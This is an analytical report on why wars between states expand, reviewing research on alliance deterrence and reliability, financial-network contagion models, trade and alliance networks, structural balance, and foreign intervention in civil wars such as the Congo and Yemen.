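A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each belligerent has the same chance, r, of having had an alliance before the war, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n belligerents had one is then

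1 − (1 − r)^n

For dyadic wars this has to equal 58 percent, which makes r about 0.35. With the same r, an alliance would precede 73 percent of wars with three belligerents and 89 percent of wars with five. If all 35 multiparty wars had three belligerents, chance would put an alliance before about 26 of them, and if they all had five, before about 31. The actual number is 32. Chance could therefore account for much of the gap, and perhaps nearly all of it if the typical multiparty war was a fairly large one. (Alliances are not really independent, since it takes at least two states to make one, so these figures are only a guide.)

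A fairer test would count only the alliances of the first two belligerents, which exist before anyone knows how large the war will be. It would also leave out wars that began with three parties, such as the Danish war of 1864, which never expanded.

The finding that alliances matter more in larger wars has the same weakness. Peace Science Digest reports that every participant in the Second World War had a prior alliance. For the First World War, it gives the share as 95 percent in one place and as 36 of 37 participants (97 percent) in another. It counts 79 participants in the Second World War, more than the number of independent states at the time, so it may be counting something other than states. Even if these shares are accurate, they mean little without the share of neutral states that also had prior alliances.

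A state can also join an ally's war for reasons other than the alliance. According to the summary, for example, the United States dragged 17 members of NATO, the western alliance founded in 1949, into the Korean War. But NATO had only 12 members in 1950, and the countries that sent troops were responding to a UN Security Council recommendation. The study's figures are good evidence that large wars without alliances are rare, but much weaker evidence that alliances made the wars large.

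### Do defence pacts prevent attacks?

All these studies begin with a war or dispute already under way, while a second line of research examines whether alliances stop states from starting one. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, Leeds (2003) sorted alliances between 1816 and 1944 by what they promised. States were less likely to start a dispute with a target that had a promise of defence, and more likely to start one when they themselves had been promised help in attacking or an outsider's neutrality, as Germany had been by the Soviet Union when Germany invaded Poland.

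In 2011, Johnson and Leeds extended the work past 1945 and found strong evidence that defence pacts deter. As Williams explains in the textbook chapter *Alliances and War*, they left out secret pacts, pacts that did not apply to the particular challenger, and one-way promises that gave the target no right to help. These exclusions make sense because a state cannot be deterred by a promise it has never heard of or one that does not cover its attack.

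Williams ran a simpler test on the years 1816 to 2014, counting any defence pact the target had with a third state, and found no clear effect in either direction. Williams suspects that the crude measure explains this, and that may well be right. Pacts may also deter some challengers and provoke others, which would leave an average effect close to zero.

Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter?*, disputed the finding that defensive alliances deter conflict. They compared states before and after forming such alliances and found that, before the nuclear age, new alliances did not deter conflict and were often followed by more of it. They found only modest signs of deterrence after 1945.

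Comparing a state with its own past controls for many lasting differences between states, such as location. But governments tend to look for allies when they are already in danger. Suppose a state's yearly risk of attack is normally 5 percent, a hostile neighbour raises it to 15 percent, and a new pact brings it down to 10 percent. A before-and-after comparison could show the risk doubling from 5 to 10 percent, although the pact had cut it by a third. Comparing allied with unallied states has a similar problem unless the researcher can measure how threatened each state was.

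Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, found little evidence in the wars from 1817 to 2007 that states strike before a hostile alliance is ready, as one would expect if alliances provoked attacks. Their formal model suggests that this is because new allies need time to make a pact effective, and in the meantime they can offer their opponent something in return for accepting it. When a united Germany joined NATO in 1990, for instance, the Soviet Union received large loans and limits on NATO's troops.

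The dispute between A and B from the start of this history illustrates the model. War was worth 52 to B if C stayed neutral and 32 if C fought for A. Suppose A and B divide the same 100 again in every round, and B values each round at 0.9 of the one before. Once A and C have a working pact, A has to give B only 32, so B loses 20 in every later round. Those losses add up to 180 in present value (20 × 0.9/0.1). If the pact has a chance r of taking effect in the next round, B will choose not to fight now only if A gives it at least 52 + 180r in this round. A has only 100 to give, so it can prevent war only if r is below about 0.27.

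A faster pact makes B want to attack, but it also gives B less time to do so. If r is 0.8, the pact takes effect before B can act four times out of five. If r is between about 0.27 and 0.44, A does better by giving up the pact, because trying for it would probably bring war. Governments therefore often avoid the pacts most likely to provoke an attack, or complete them before the other side can attack.

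### Weak alliances and escalation

Some scholars accept that pacts deter challengers but suspect that they also make the disputes that still occur more likely to become wars, because a state with allies might refuse to compromise. Johnson and Wolford (2023), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, argue that this overlooks what the protected state knows about its ally. A challenger usually picks a target whose ally looks unreliable. If the target has the same doubts, it will make concessions to avoid fighting alone.

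They tested this on pairs of states from 1816 to 2000. They counted an ally's reliability as doubtful if its military strength had recently risen or fallen. This was reasonable because Leeds had found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* that changes in states' power or in how they make policy strongly predicted broken promises. States with doubtful allies did face more disputes, but those disputes were less likely to escalate than disputes involving reliable allies.

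The argument holds only if the target knows at least as much about its ally as the challenger does. That is usually plausible, because allies talk and share plans. The dangerous cases are those in which the target trusts its ally but the challenger does not, as when Germany attacked Poland in 1939.

### How often allies keep their promises

Attackers would have good reason to doubt alliances if allies usually stayed out of wars. The first statistical studies, by Sabrosky and by Siverson and King, suggested that allies do usually stay out, but later estimates are very different.

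| Study | Period | Share of promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky; Siverson and King | Early nineteenth century to 1965 | About a quarter |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1944 | 74.5 percent |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | 50 percent; 41 percent for defence pacts |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About two hundred years | About two-thirds |

Early studies measured whether a state fought beside its ally in a war. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) measured whether it did what it had promised. Many treaties require only neutrality or consultation, and others apply only to certain enemies or places. On the early measure, Italy failed its allies in 1914, although its treaty did not oblige it to join a war they had started. Judging states by the terms of their treaties roughly tripled the estimate of how often they honored their alliances.

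In 2018, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann applied the same approach to a longer period and found that states kept a smaller share of their alliance promises. Storm (2023) examines why in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defence research institute. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data contain 59 tests of defence pacts before 1945 and 43 afterwards. Storm's percentages are consistent with 36 promises kept in the first period (61 percent) and six in the second (14 percent).

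By this measure the United States did not keep a single alliance promise between 1945 and 2003. Storm finds five cases in which it might have owed help, and they show that the measure can give odd results. Two come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without breaking its promise to the other. Two more were crises over islands held by Taiwan. In the second, in 1958, American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys, but this did not count because an ally had to lose at least 100 soldiers in the war or send at least 1,000 to it. Its treaty with Taiwan required the United States only to "act to meet the common danger" according to its constitution.

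NATO has invoked its promise of mutual defence only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that case does not count either, because the attackers were not a state.

The newest estimate comes from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025). They collected new data and tried several definitions, counting by alliance and by individual ally. They also found lower reliability after 1945, especially among alliances with many members, though a few closely related cases account for that group's low figure. Two-thirds is probably the best single estimate of reliability for the whole period, but it would be rash to apply it to a particular alliance today.

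IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* reports research by Gibler and Nieman that found democracies were no more reliable as allies than other states. People often expect them to be, since their leaders have to answer for broken promises. In Gibler and Nieman's results, reliability depended on a state's strategic situation and its opportunities to back out. This fits the behavior of Italy and Romania, which stayed neutral in 1914 despite their alliances with Germany and Austria-Hungary.

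### The wars that never enter the data

All these rates come from alliances that failed to prevent a war. An attacker that expects an ally to fight will often leave the target alone, so the alliance is never tested. The alliances that attackers do test are likely to be the weaker ones. Storm calculates that only 19 percent of the defence pacts in force between 1945 and 2003 faced a test in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, compared with 53 percent of those in force between 1816 and 1944. Few of the later tests involved major powers. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann suggest that nuclear weapons may be the reason. If so, nuclear weapons as well as the treaty may explain why an alliance like NATO has seldom been tested.

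Studying only the wars that happen can make allies look much less reliable than they are. In an invented example, 100 threatened states each have one ally. Of these allies, 80 would certainly fight and 20 certainly would not, and attackers can usually tell which are which. They attack 4 of the states with reliable allies and 10 of those with unreliable ones. Allies therefore keep their promises in only 4 of the 14 wars, or 29 percent, although 80 percent of all 100 allies would have done so.

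Now suppose that without any alliances, attackers would have gone to war with 50 of the hundred states, and nobody else would have joined. The alliances have then prevented 36 wars and caused all four expansions. A researcher with a list of only the 14 wars that happened would correctly find that four expanded because an ally joined, but would not see the 36 that were prevented.

A state that attacks even though it expects its target's ally to fight has either accepted a larger war or thinks it can win one, as Japan did when it attacked the United States in 1941. Such an attacker is harder to deter and may be harder to stop, so the wars that alliances fail to prevent may be especially large.

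Whether alliances do more good than harm therefore depends on how much worse the expanded wars are. By Liebel's figures, excluding the two world wars, an expanded war killed about 2.4 times as many soldiers as one that did not expand. At that ratio, the 14 wars in the example would kill about as many soldiers as 20 two-state wars, far fewer than the 50 that would have happened without alliances. If the world wars are included, the ratio is about 18, and the 14 wars would kill about as many soldiers as 83 two-state wars. With numbers like these, the answer depends mostly on how much alliances contributed to the world wars.

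## When more ties make a network safer and when they spread a shock

Studies of alliances and borders are mostly about what makes one state join a war. How far the war can spread also depends on how all the states are tied to one another, and adding ties can either stop a shock or pass it on. The mathematics is clearest for banks, which lend to one another and can fail when a borrower does not repay.

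### Sharing a loss

Suppose a bank fails while owing 20, and its lenders recover nothing. Each lender has capital of 4, which is the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, and it fails if it loses more than that. If three lenders shared the loan equally, each loses 6.7 and all three fail. If ten shared it, each loses 2 and all ten survive. In general, when a debt of A is spread over k lenders with capital c each, failure spreads only if

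A/k > c

Now suppose the bank owed 50. Ten lenders would lose 5 each, and all ten would fail. If only three had lent to it, those three would fail and the other seven would be safe, provided they had not lent to the three. The ten lenders' combined capital is 40, so sharing the loss saves all of them when the debt is between 12 and 40 but ruins all of them when it is larger.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved a general version of this. Their banks all lend and borrow the same total amount, and differ only in whom they deal with. In a complete network each bank owes equal amounts to all the others, while in a ring each owes everything to a single neighbour. One bank then suffers a loss. The critical size of that loss is

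n(a − v)

where n is the number of banks, a is a bank's normal income and v is what it must pay to depositors and other outsiders first. This is the spare money of all the banks put together. If the loss is smaller, and the debts between banks are large enough for failure to spread at all, the complete network is the safest arrangement and the ring is the most dangerous. If the loss is larger, the complete network becomes as dangerous as the ring and every bank in it fails.

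The earlier example fits this formula. Eleven banks that can each spare 4 have 44 between them. A bank that loses 44 can cover 4 itself, leaving 40, which is the most its ten lenders can cover.

When the loss is very large, a banking network made up of separate groups with only weak links between them is safer than one in which every bank is linked to every other. More of the loss falls on the depositors of the banks in one group, and less of it reaches the other banks.

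Even when a loss is small, sharing it more equally does not always help. If a bank fails owing 4.2 to each of two lenders, and each lender has capital of 4, both lenders fail. If the bank instead owed 4.6 to one and 3.8 to the other, only the first would fail. Acemoglu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a slightly unequal split saves a bank that is close to failing.

All these results depend on a threshold, since a bank either pays its debts or defaults. Acemoglu and other colleagues had earlier studied industries that supply one another, where losses pass along roughly in proportion. They found that a ring was as stable as any other network in which all members have equal weight. Entering a war also involves a threshold, which is the best reason to think that the mathematics of banks can help explain how wars spread.

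### Rare cascades that reach every bank

A failed lender may also owe money, so its own lenders can fail next. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, simulated these further rounds with 1,000 banks and random loans between them. Each bank had capital worth 4 percent of its assets. Loans to other banks made up 20 percent of its assets, split equally among its borrowers. When one borrower fails, a bank with four borrowers loses 5 percent of its assets, which is more than its capital, so it fails too, while a bank with eight borrowers loses 2.5 percent and survives.

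A cascade keeps growing if each failure causes more than one further failure on average. When banks make more loans to one another, each failed bank harms more lenders, but fewer of those lenders are weak enough for a single loss to ruin them. Wide cascades are therefore possible only when the number of links is between a lower and an upper limit.

Gai and Kapadia simulated the failure of one bank in each of 1,000 random networks, then repeated this for different average numbers of borrowers per bank. They counted the result as a cascade only if more than 5 percent of the banks failed. Cascades were most common when banks had an average of three to four borrowers, where about 80 percent of the first failures set one off. When the average was above eight, at most five of every 1,000 trials produced a cascade, but every bank failed in each of those cascades.

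A cascade in such a dense network brings down every bank because a bank with eight borrowers can survive the failure of one of them but not two. Once a fair share of the banks have failed, most of the survivors have lent to at least two of the failed banks. The average number of failures understates this danger, since five complete collapses in 1,000 trials average out to only five failed banks per trial, or half a percent of the network.

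Economists call such a network robust yet fragile because it absorbs most shocks but occasionally spreads one to nearly every member. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, this happens when the initial loss is unusually large. In Gai and Kapadia's simulations, the first failure is always of the same kind, and the damage depends on which bank it hits and the pattern of loans around that bank.

A long record of contained shocks is therefore weak evidence of safety. If one failure in 200 sets off a total cascade, a network will still get through 100 failures without a cascade about 61 percent of the time. The later version of the paper, *Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia 2010), applies this reasoning to the years before 2007, when banks had survived some fairly large shocks. A general downturn can also reduce every bank's capital, which makes a dense network dangerous again.

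In these simulations, a bank with more borrowers lends less to each, so every link carries a smaller risk. Gai and Kapadia note that if a bank's total lending grew faster than its number of borrowers, extra links would only add danger. This assumption matters particularly for alliances because a state that signs a second defence pact does not usually halve its commitment to the first, so it can be drawn into the wars of two allies instead of one.

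### Why alliances alone may not keep the peace

Alliances can still make states safer by pooling their strength. Jackson and Nei (2015), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, asked whether any pattern of alliances could both prevent war and last. In their model, an alliance allows two countries to coordinate an attack or a defence but does not oblige either to help. A country is vulnerable if an aggressor and some of the aggressor's allies are together stronger than the country and those of its own allies that have not joined the attack. The model multiplies the defenders' strength by a factor, γ, which is above 1 if defending is easier than attacking.

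Jackson and Nei call a network war-stable if it meets three conditions:

- No country is vulnerable.
- No two countries could form a new alliance that would make a third country vulnerable to them.
- Every alliance is necessary, because a country that dropped one would become vulnerable.

The last condition reflects the assumption that alliances cost something to maintain, so no country keeps one without a reason.

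Without trade, no network containing alliances can meet all three conditions. Suppose a country with strength 3 has an ally with strength 2 and an enemy with strength 4, and defence has no special advantage (γ = 1). The country would lose alone but is safe with its ally, because their combined strength is 5, so the alliance is necessary. But the enemy can offer the ally a share of the spoils to change sides, and the two of them would then have 6 against 3. Any ally whose help is decisive is also worth winning over, so an alliance that meets the third condition leads to a breach of the second.

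The one exception is when even the weakest country could hold off the two strongest together, in which case the stable network has no alliances.

The bidding for Italy in 1915 and Romania in 1916 was much like this, although neither was helping its ally Austria-Hungary to fight. But the model includes no penalty for betraying an ally. The calculation of whether to join a war, at the start of this report, did count a loss for breaking a promise. If that loss were larger than the ally's share of the spoils, the alliance would hold. The proof also assumes that the winner of a war always gains more than it loses.

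The result also depends on who can attack together. The main version of Jackson and Nei's model lets an aggressor bring in any of its allies, even if they have no ties with one another. War-stable networks do exist if all the attackers must be allied with one another, attacking is easier than defending, and there are enough countries of equal strength.

### How trade can make alliances last

When Jackson and Nei added trade to the model, countries gained a reason to keep allies they did not need for defence. An attacker also had to set the trade it would lose against its share of the spoils. Suppose that all countries are equally strong and each does best with d trading partners. If the spoils of conquest are worth no more than twice what a country gains from its last partner, no country will help to attack a partner, because at least two attackers would have to share the spoils. Any network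 in which every country has d partners is then stable if

γ ≥ (d + 1)/(d − 1)

Defenders with three partners each must be able to hold off attackers twice as strong as they are, but with ten partners each, the attackers they must be able to hold off are only 1.22 times as strong.

Without that limit on the spoils, the arrangement of alliances matters more. If every country is allied with every other, all the rest can combine against one. But a network can be stable however large the spoils are if countries have few allies in common. If each country has ten allies and no pair shares more than two, stability requires γ to be at least 11/7, or about 1.57.

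### Did trade cause the peace after 1945?

Jackson and Nei find that history since 1816 is consistent with their model, because alliances became more numerous and lasted longer while wars became rarer.

| Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances per country | 2.5 (1816–1950) | 10.5 (1951–2003) |
| Alliances still in force five years later | 70 percent (1816–1950) | 95 percent (1950–2003) |
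| Wars per pair of countries per year | 0.00056 (1820–1959) | 0.00005 (1960–2000) |
| Wars per country per year | 0.012 (1820–1959) | 0.004 (1960–2000) |
| Military disputes per pair per year, including wars | 0.006 (1820–1959) | 0.003 (1960–2000) |

The roughly tenfold fall in wars per pair of states exaggerates the change, because many of the new pairs were too far apart to fight. The number of states grew from 75 in 1950 to 192 in 2003, which raised the number of possible pairs from 2,775 to 18,336. Wars per state fell only threefold. Some of that fall also reflects the growing number of states, since Clauset found that the timing of new wars was consistent with a constant rate from 1823 to 2003.

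The growth in alliances is also less impressive than it looks, because Jackson and Nei include treaties that promise only consultation and because one large treaty creates many ties at once. When 12 countries founded NATO in 1949, each gained 11 allies with a single signature.

The growth of trade does not fit the timing of the fall in wars well. By Jackson and Nei's own figures, world exports were 11.9 percent of output in 1913, 7.1 percent in 1950 and 11.7 percent in 1973. Wars per pair of states averaged 0.00006 a year from 1950 to 2000 and 0.00005 from 1970 to 2000. Those averages imply a rate of roughly 0.00008 for 1950–69, about a seventh of the rate before 1950. Most of the fall therefore came before trade had regained its 1913 level, which had not prevented the First World War.

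Jackson and Nei argue that the number of trading partners matters more than the amount of trade. This fits the model more closely, since d counts partners. According to Pacific Standard's *War and Peace … and International Trade*, the average country had about three partners in 1870 and eventually between 17 and 34, depending on the definition. But this steady rise does not easily explain an abrupt fall in wars around 1950.

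Nuclear weapons fit the date better. Jackson and Nei argue that these weapons cannot have stabilized alliances without trade, because their proof holds for any distribution of military strength and any advantage to defenders. But the proof assumes that winning a war always leaves the victor better off, and nuclear weapons are supposed to prevent war by making victory not worth the damage. The proof therefore cannot rule out the main way these weapons might have kept the peace.

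Jackson and Nei are more convincing when they ask why so many countries without nuclear weapons have kept their alliances and lived in relative peace. A nuclear ally's protection may explain some of these cases, but it can hardly explain all of them.

After 1945, countries also became richer, more of them became democracies, and for forty years the United States and the Soviet Union led two rival blocs. Jackson and Nei reply that relative peace outlasted the blocs, and cite research in which poor democracies were more likely than other states to fight one another. These are reasonable objections to any single explanation, including trade. Apart from Korea, Vietnam and the Falklands, the wars since 1950 generally had a poorer country with little trade on at least one side, and such countries also tended to lack nuclear weapons and stable democratic government.

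Comparisons of individual pairs of countries give some support to the idea that trade reduces war. Among countries within 1,000 kilometres of each other from 1950 to 2000, Jackson and Nei found that pairs with more trade were much less likely to be at war. War itself destroys trade, so they also ran the analysis using only the first year of each war. The estimated effect was then about a third as large, and was not statistically significant once they accounted for the same pairs appearing in the data year after year.

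Chen's related theory is that a state avoids attacking countries whose allies it trades with, because those allies could cut off the trade. Chen found that such ties reduced military disputes. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* (Choi 2024) repeated the analysis for wars and found no significant effect. Choi takes this as evidence against the theory, but the estimate for war had the expected sign and was larger than the one for disputes. It was also very uncertain because wars are rare, so the result leaves open whether the theory holds for wars.

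Alliances may also lead to trade. *Quantifying dynamical spillover in co-evolving multiplex networks* reports that two states were considerably more likely to begin trading after they became allies than if the two steps were unrelated. Countries that already felt safe with each other may therefore have formed both kinds of tie. Trade probably made peace more durable in some places, but the evidence does not show that it caused the large fall in wars around 1950.

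### The count of 95 wars

Jackson and Nei point to the make-up of past coalitions as one reason to study networks instead of fixed blocs. They write that 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 had at least three countries on one side, and that no fully allied group of three or more fought another such group in any of them. That count must be wrong, because 95 is the total number of wars between states in those years, the same set Clauset studied. Jackson and Nei also say that 40 percent of wars in those years involved more than two countries, which would be only 38 of the 95.

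So at most about 38 wars could have had three countries on one side, and fewer could have had three on both, which makes it less surprising that none of these pitted one fully allied group against another. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, also concluded that more than 30 percent of the 95 wars need a correction to at least one important entry, such as who took part or who started the war. Jackson and Nei used those entries to divide coalitions into attackers and defenders.

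The mistake does not affect their proofs. It weakens their reason for letting attackers combine without being allied with one another, as they can in the main version of the model, which has no stable alliances. They also report that attacking coalitions had 61 percent of the possible alliances among their members, compared with 33 percent for defending coalitions. Real attackers were therefore more closely allied than the main version requires.

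### Friends, enemies and states in between

Jackson and Nei's network contains only friendly ties. Structural balance, an idea the psychologist Fritz Heider developed in the 1940s, also covers hostile ones. Three states are in balance if all are friends, or if two friends have a common enemy. They are out of balance if one state is friendly with two that are enemies, because that state will come under pressure to choose.

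If every two states are either friends or enemies and every group of three is in balance, the whole system must form one friendly camp or two hostile ones. This is because any state's friends must be friends with one another, its enemies must also be friends with one another, and each of its friends must be an enemy of each of its enemies.

The physicists Tibor Antal, Paul Krapivsky and Sidney Redner studied how a group could reach such a state by changing one relationship at a time. In *Social Balance on Networks* (2006), they used the European powers from 1872 to 1907 as an illustration. By 1907 the powers had formed two camps, the Triple Alliance and the Entente.

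A balanced system can be stable and still let a war spread. Two camps of three states have nine hostile pairs between them. If any of those pairs goes to war, each of the other four states is a friend of one side and an enemy of the other, so none has mixed loyalties that might keep it out. An unbalanced tie can therefore help to contain a war. In 1914, Italy was Germany's ally but also had an understanding with France, and it stayed out. This is consistent with Aydin's finding that states with important trade on both sides tended not to join disputes.

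Real relations are seldom so simple. *Statistical physics of balance theory* analyses relations among 21 states and other parties in the Middle East in December 2015, and has to include neutral or mistrustful ties as well as friendly and hostile ones. States can also keep unbalanced ties for a long time. Jackson and Nei note that the United States was allied with both India and Pakistan.

### Do economic ties make states join?

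Jackson and Nei assume that countries that trade substantially with each other can come to each other's defence, and that potential attackers consider this. But trade may also make a country reluctant to fight for anyone. In *What Makes a World War?*, Ruggiero (2023) tried to measure which effect is stronger, using 2,436 military disputes from 1816 to 2014.

In Ruggiero's model, one country decides whether to attack another, and the remaining countries then decide whether to join. None of them knows for certain what the others will do. Each country cares about its own gains and losses and, to some extent, those of the countries it has economic ties with. Ruggiero estimated this greater concern for trading partners from how countries behaved, rather than assuming it.

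In every period, economic ties made outside states less willing to join a war. This reduced the expected size of wars, but before the end of the Cold War it also made attacks more likely, because attackers expected less opposition. Since then, economic ties have discouraged states from attacking as well as from joining. Ruggiero suggests that greater trade made partners' interests diverge, and that countries now fight mainly for gains that go only to those who take part.

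The finding that ties encouraged attacks depends partly on how Ruggiero sorted the states that never joined. A bystander counted as a possible supporter of the attacker only if it had a military alliance with the attacker or a long-standing rivalry with the target; all others counted as possible defenders. This rule puts more states on the target's side, so anything that keeps bystanders out will tend to help the attacker. Many of these possible defenders would probably never have fought for the target. Ruggiero also had to estimate all trade before 1870 and some later trade.

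The size of the effect is uncertain too. In a simulated crisis over Taiwan after the Cold War, removing all international trade made war only slightly more likely and slightly larger. If Ruggiero is right that trade discourages states from joining wars, fewer trading partners would defend a victim, so dense networks would deter attacks less than Jackson and Nei suppose. Trade would then keep wars small mainly by discouraging outsiders from joining them.

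Ruggiero found that wars also tended to be larger when power was more unequal, because countries on the stronger side became more willing to fight. These estimates suggest that joining is more attractive when the result is already fairly clear, even though an outsider may affect the result most when the sides are evenly matched. The late entries into the First World War fit this pattern better than they fit the idea that states usually join to stop the stronger side from winning.

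### Where the comparison with banks fails

Gai and Kapadia point out that the banks in their model don't choose whether to default. A bank that has lost more than its capital fails, whatever its managers want or other banks expect. But a state decides whether to join a war, and other states can try to predict its decision, so applying results about banks to wars can mislead in at least two ways.

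Ties between states affect how often the first shock occurs, as well as how far it spreads. In the bank models, the first failure comes from outside and is just as likely in a dense network as in a sparse one. But an attacker chooses whether to start a war and whom to attack, and it may not attack if it expects ten states to defend its target. A study of only the wars that happened would miss this effect.

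One state's entry into a war can also keep another out, whereas each additional failure in a banking network pushes the remaining banks closer to failing. In the earlier example of four states, C's entry could deter D, and C itself stayed out if it thought D was likely to follow. A war can therefore stop spreading because a state expects its own entry to draw in others.

Governments often predict badly. Gallop reports that about 15 percent of military disputes with more than two parties became wars, compared with 2 percent of disputes between two. This difference must arise partly because dangerous disputes attract outsiders, so outside involvement does not necessarily make war seven times as likely. But the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that foresight usually stops a dispute from growing before it becomes dangerous.

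States also have more time to react than banks do. Gai and Kapadia keep the loans in their network fixed during a crisis because they expect failures to spread too fast for banks to change their behaviour. In 1914 Italy had nine months to compare offers, and even Britain had several days to decide. A state would behave much more like a failing bank if its government had given up the decision in advance. France and Russia had done so on paper, but neither followed the automatic mobilization clause in their convention.

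## Civil wars that drew in other states, from the Congo to Yemen

At least seven foreign armies fought in the Congo war of 1998 to 2003, one of the widest wars of recent times. Because it began as a rebellion, it counts as a civil war and is left out of the Correlates of War list of wars between states. Studies that use only that list therefore miss a common way for a war to expand.

A civil war usually becomes international gradually. A foreign government gives one side troops, arms, money or sanctuary across the border, where fighters can train and recover. A rival of that government then helps the other side, to prevent a victory or make the war more expensive. Sending arms costs far less than fighting and is easier to deny, so it attracts states that would never join a war openly.

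Such help can still lead to open conflict. In *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad* (2008), Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz found that states with civil wars were more likely to have military disputes with other states, and that these disputes arose mainly from attempts to influence the civil war.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program calls a civil conflict internationalized if a foreign government sends troops to fight for either side. By that measure, 13 of the 39 civil conflicts active in 2014 were internationalized, and the share was generally higher in later years. The count leaves out conflicts in which foreign states send only arms or money, so it understates foreign involvement.

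### Why states back rebels

In *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (2011), Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham treated foreign support as a bargain that either side might refuse. The sponsor gets the rebels to weaken its enemy, but cannot be sure they will use its weapons as it wishes. In return for the help, the rebels may have to take orders from the sponsor.

In a comparison of individual rebel groups, moderately strong ones were the most likely to have a foreign sponsor. Weak groups are unlikely to achieve much for a sponsor, while very strong ones have less need to accept a sponsor's conditions. Support was also more likely when the rebels had sympathizers abroad, such as members of the same ethnic group, and when the government they were fighting had an international rival.

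Rebels were also more likely to get foreign help if the government they were fighting had it. This fits the idea that one state's intervention provokes another's, but the order of events is hard to establish, because a government may look for a foreign ally when another state is already arming the rebels.

### The Congo war, 1998 to 2003

The war in the Congo grew out of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, in which Hutu extremists killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. After a Tutsi-led rebel army took power, many of the killers fled to Zaire among more than a million refugees and raided Rwanda from there. In 1996 Rwanda and Uganda backed a rebellion led by Laurent-Désiré Kabila, who took power the next year and renamed the country the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

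Kabila soon tired of his sponsors and ordered Rwandan troops to leave in July 1998. On 2 August a new rebellion began in the east, backed by Rwanda and Uganda. Rwanda also flew soldiers across the country to a base near the Atlantic, from which they advanced on the capital, Kinshasa. They might well have taken it if Angola and Zimbabwe had not sent troops to save Kabila later that month. Namibia and Chad also fought for him, and Burundi sent troops to fight against him.

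Most of these states intervened because of their own civil wars. Rwanda, Uganda and Burundi wanted to destroy rebels who used eastern Congo as a sanctuary. Angola feared that a new government in Kinshasa would shelter UNITA, the movement it was fighting at home. Sudan and Uganda were already arming rebels in each other's countries, and Kabila turned to Sudan for help. Several separate civil wars therefore merged, much as the wars in Europe and Asia had by 1941.

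Borders explain only part of this pattern. Congo had nine neighbours, and four of them sent armies. Tanzania and Zambia stayed out, and Zambia hosted the talks that produced a ceasefire agreement in July 1999. Zimbabwe, Namibia and Chad fought despite not bordering Congo. Zimbabwe had lent Kabila money and hoped for mining contracts.

Zimbabwe, Angola and Namibia said they were defending the Congo, a fellow member of the Southern African Development Community, against invasion. But the organization had no mutual defence pact at the time, and South Africa, its strongest member, favoured negotiation. The three governments used collective defence to justify their own intervention, but this did not commit other members to join them.

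The war also created new motives for fighting. A panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council in 2001 that foreign armies were profiting from Congo's minerals. Rwanda and Uganda had entered the war as partners but backed rival rebel movements and fought each other in Kisangani in 1999 and 2000. Most foreign troops left in 2002 and 2003 under separate agreements, and the main Congolese parties formed a joint government, but fighting continued in the east. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organization, estimated that the conflict had caused 5.4 million deaths by 2007, mostly from disease and hunger, though other researchers think this figure is far too high.

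### How allies and enemies changed each group's fighting

In *Networks in Conflict* (2017), the economists König, Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti used this war to measure how one group's fighting affects another's. They studied 80 armed groups, including foreign armies, from 1998 to 2010, and recorded which were allies and which were enemies. In their model, a group's success depends on

own fighting + β × allies' fighting − γ × enemies' fighting

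Here β measures how much an ally's efforts help and γ how much an enemy's efforts hurt. Fighting uses up resources, so each group fights only as much as seems worthwhile. It can fight less and still keep its share of the spoils when its allies fight more, but it has to fight more to keep that share when its enemies do.

This is hard to test because violence can rise everywhere at once for a shared reason, such as a jump in mineral prices. Enemies would then seem to be reacting to each other even if they were not. König and colleagues therefore used rainfall, which changes how much a group fights, partly because good harvests make fighting less attractive. If a group's fighting changed after rain in its enemy's home area, the group was probably reacting to its enemy.

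Both effects had the predicted direction. Each extra violent event by a group's enemies led it to add roughly a tenth of an event of its own, and each extra event by its allies led it to cut its own fighting by roughly as much. These small effects add up across a network. Suppose a foreign army that has three enemies and one ally arrives and takes part in 100 violent events a year. The enemies add about 30 events between them and the ally drops about 10, so violence rises by about 120 events instead of 100, even before the other groups react to one another.

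A new party with more allies than enemies would have the opposite effect on the other parties. In the simulations, withdrawing the foreign armies substantially reduced total fighting.

The study measures escalation among groups that were already fighting, so it cannot show why Angola or Zimbabwe entered the war. Its main estimates also treat alliances as fixed, although Rwanda and Uganda went from partners to enemies. Still, the finding that allies leave the fighting to one another helps correct the idea that an alliance is always as strong as its members combined.

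### The war on Iran and the war in Yemen

Yemen's civil war had involved other states for more than a decade when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Houthis, an armed movement from the north, had taken the capital, Sanaa, in 2014. Saudi Arabia intervened the next year to support the internationally recognized government, and Iran armed the Houthis. A truce in 2022 stopped most of the fighting between the Saudis and the Houthis but did not end the war.

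The opening strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026). Iran responded partly by striking energy plants, civilian infrastructure and American interests in Saudi Arabia, although the Saudi government had opposed the war and tried to restrain President Trump (Al Lawati, *Saudi Arabia turns to Muslim military heavyweights in landmark defense pact*, 2026). Iran's direct attacks mostly stopped after a ceasefire on 8 April, but Iran-backed groups in Yemen and Iraq kept attacking Saudi Arabia.

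Pakistan brokered an interim agreement between the United States and Iran in June. About three weeks later, the two sides exchanged fire again and Trump declared the truce over, AFP reported on 10 July (*Trumps says agreed to more Iran talks but insists truce over*, 2026).

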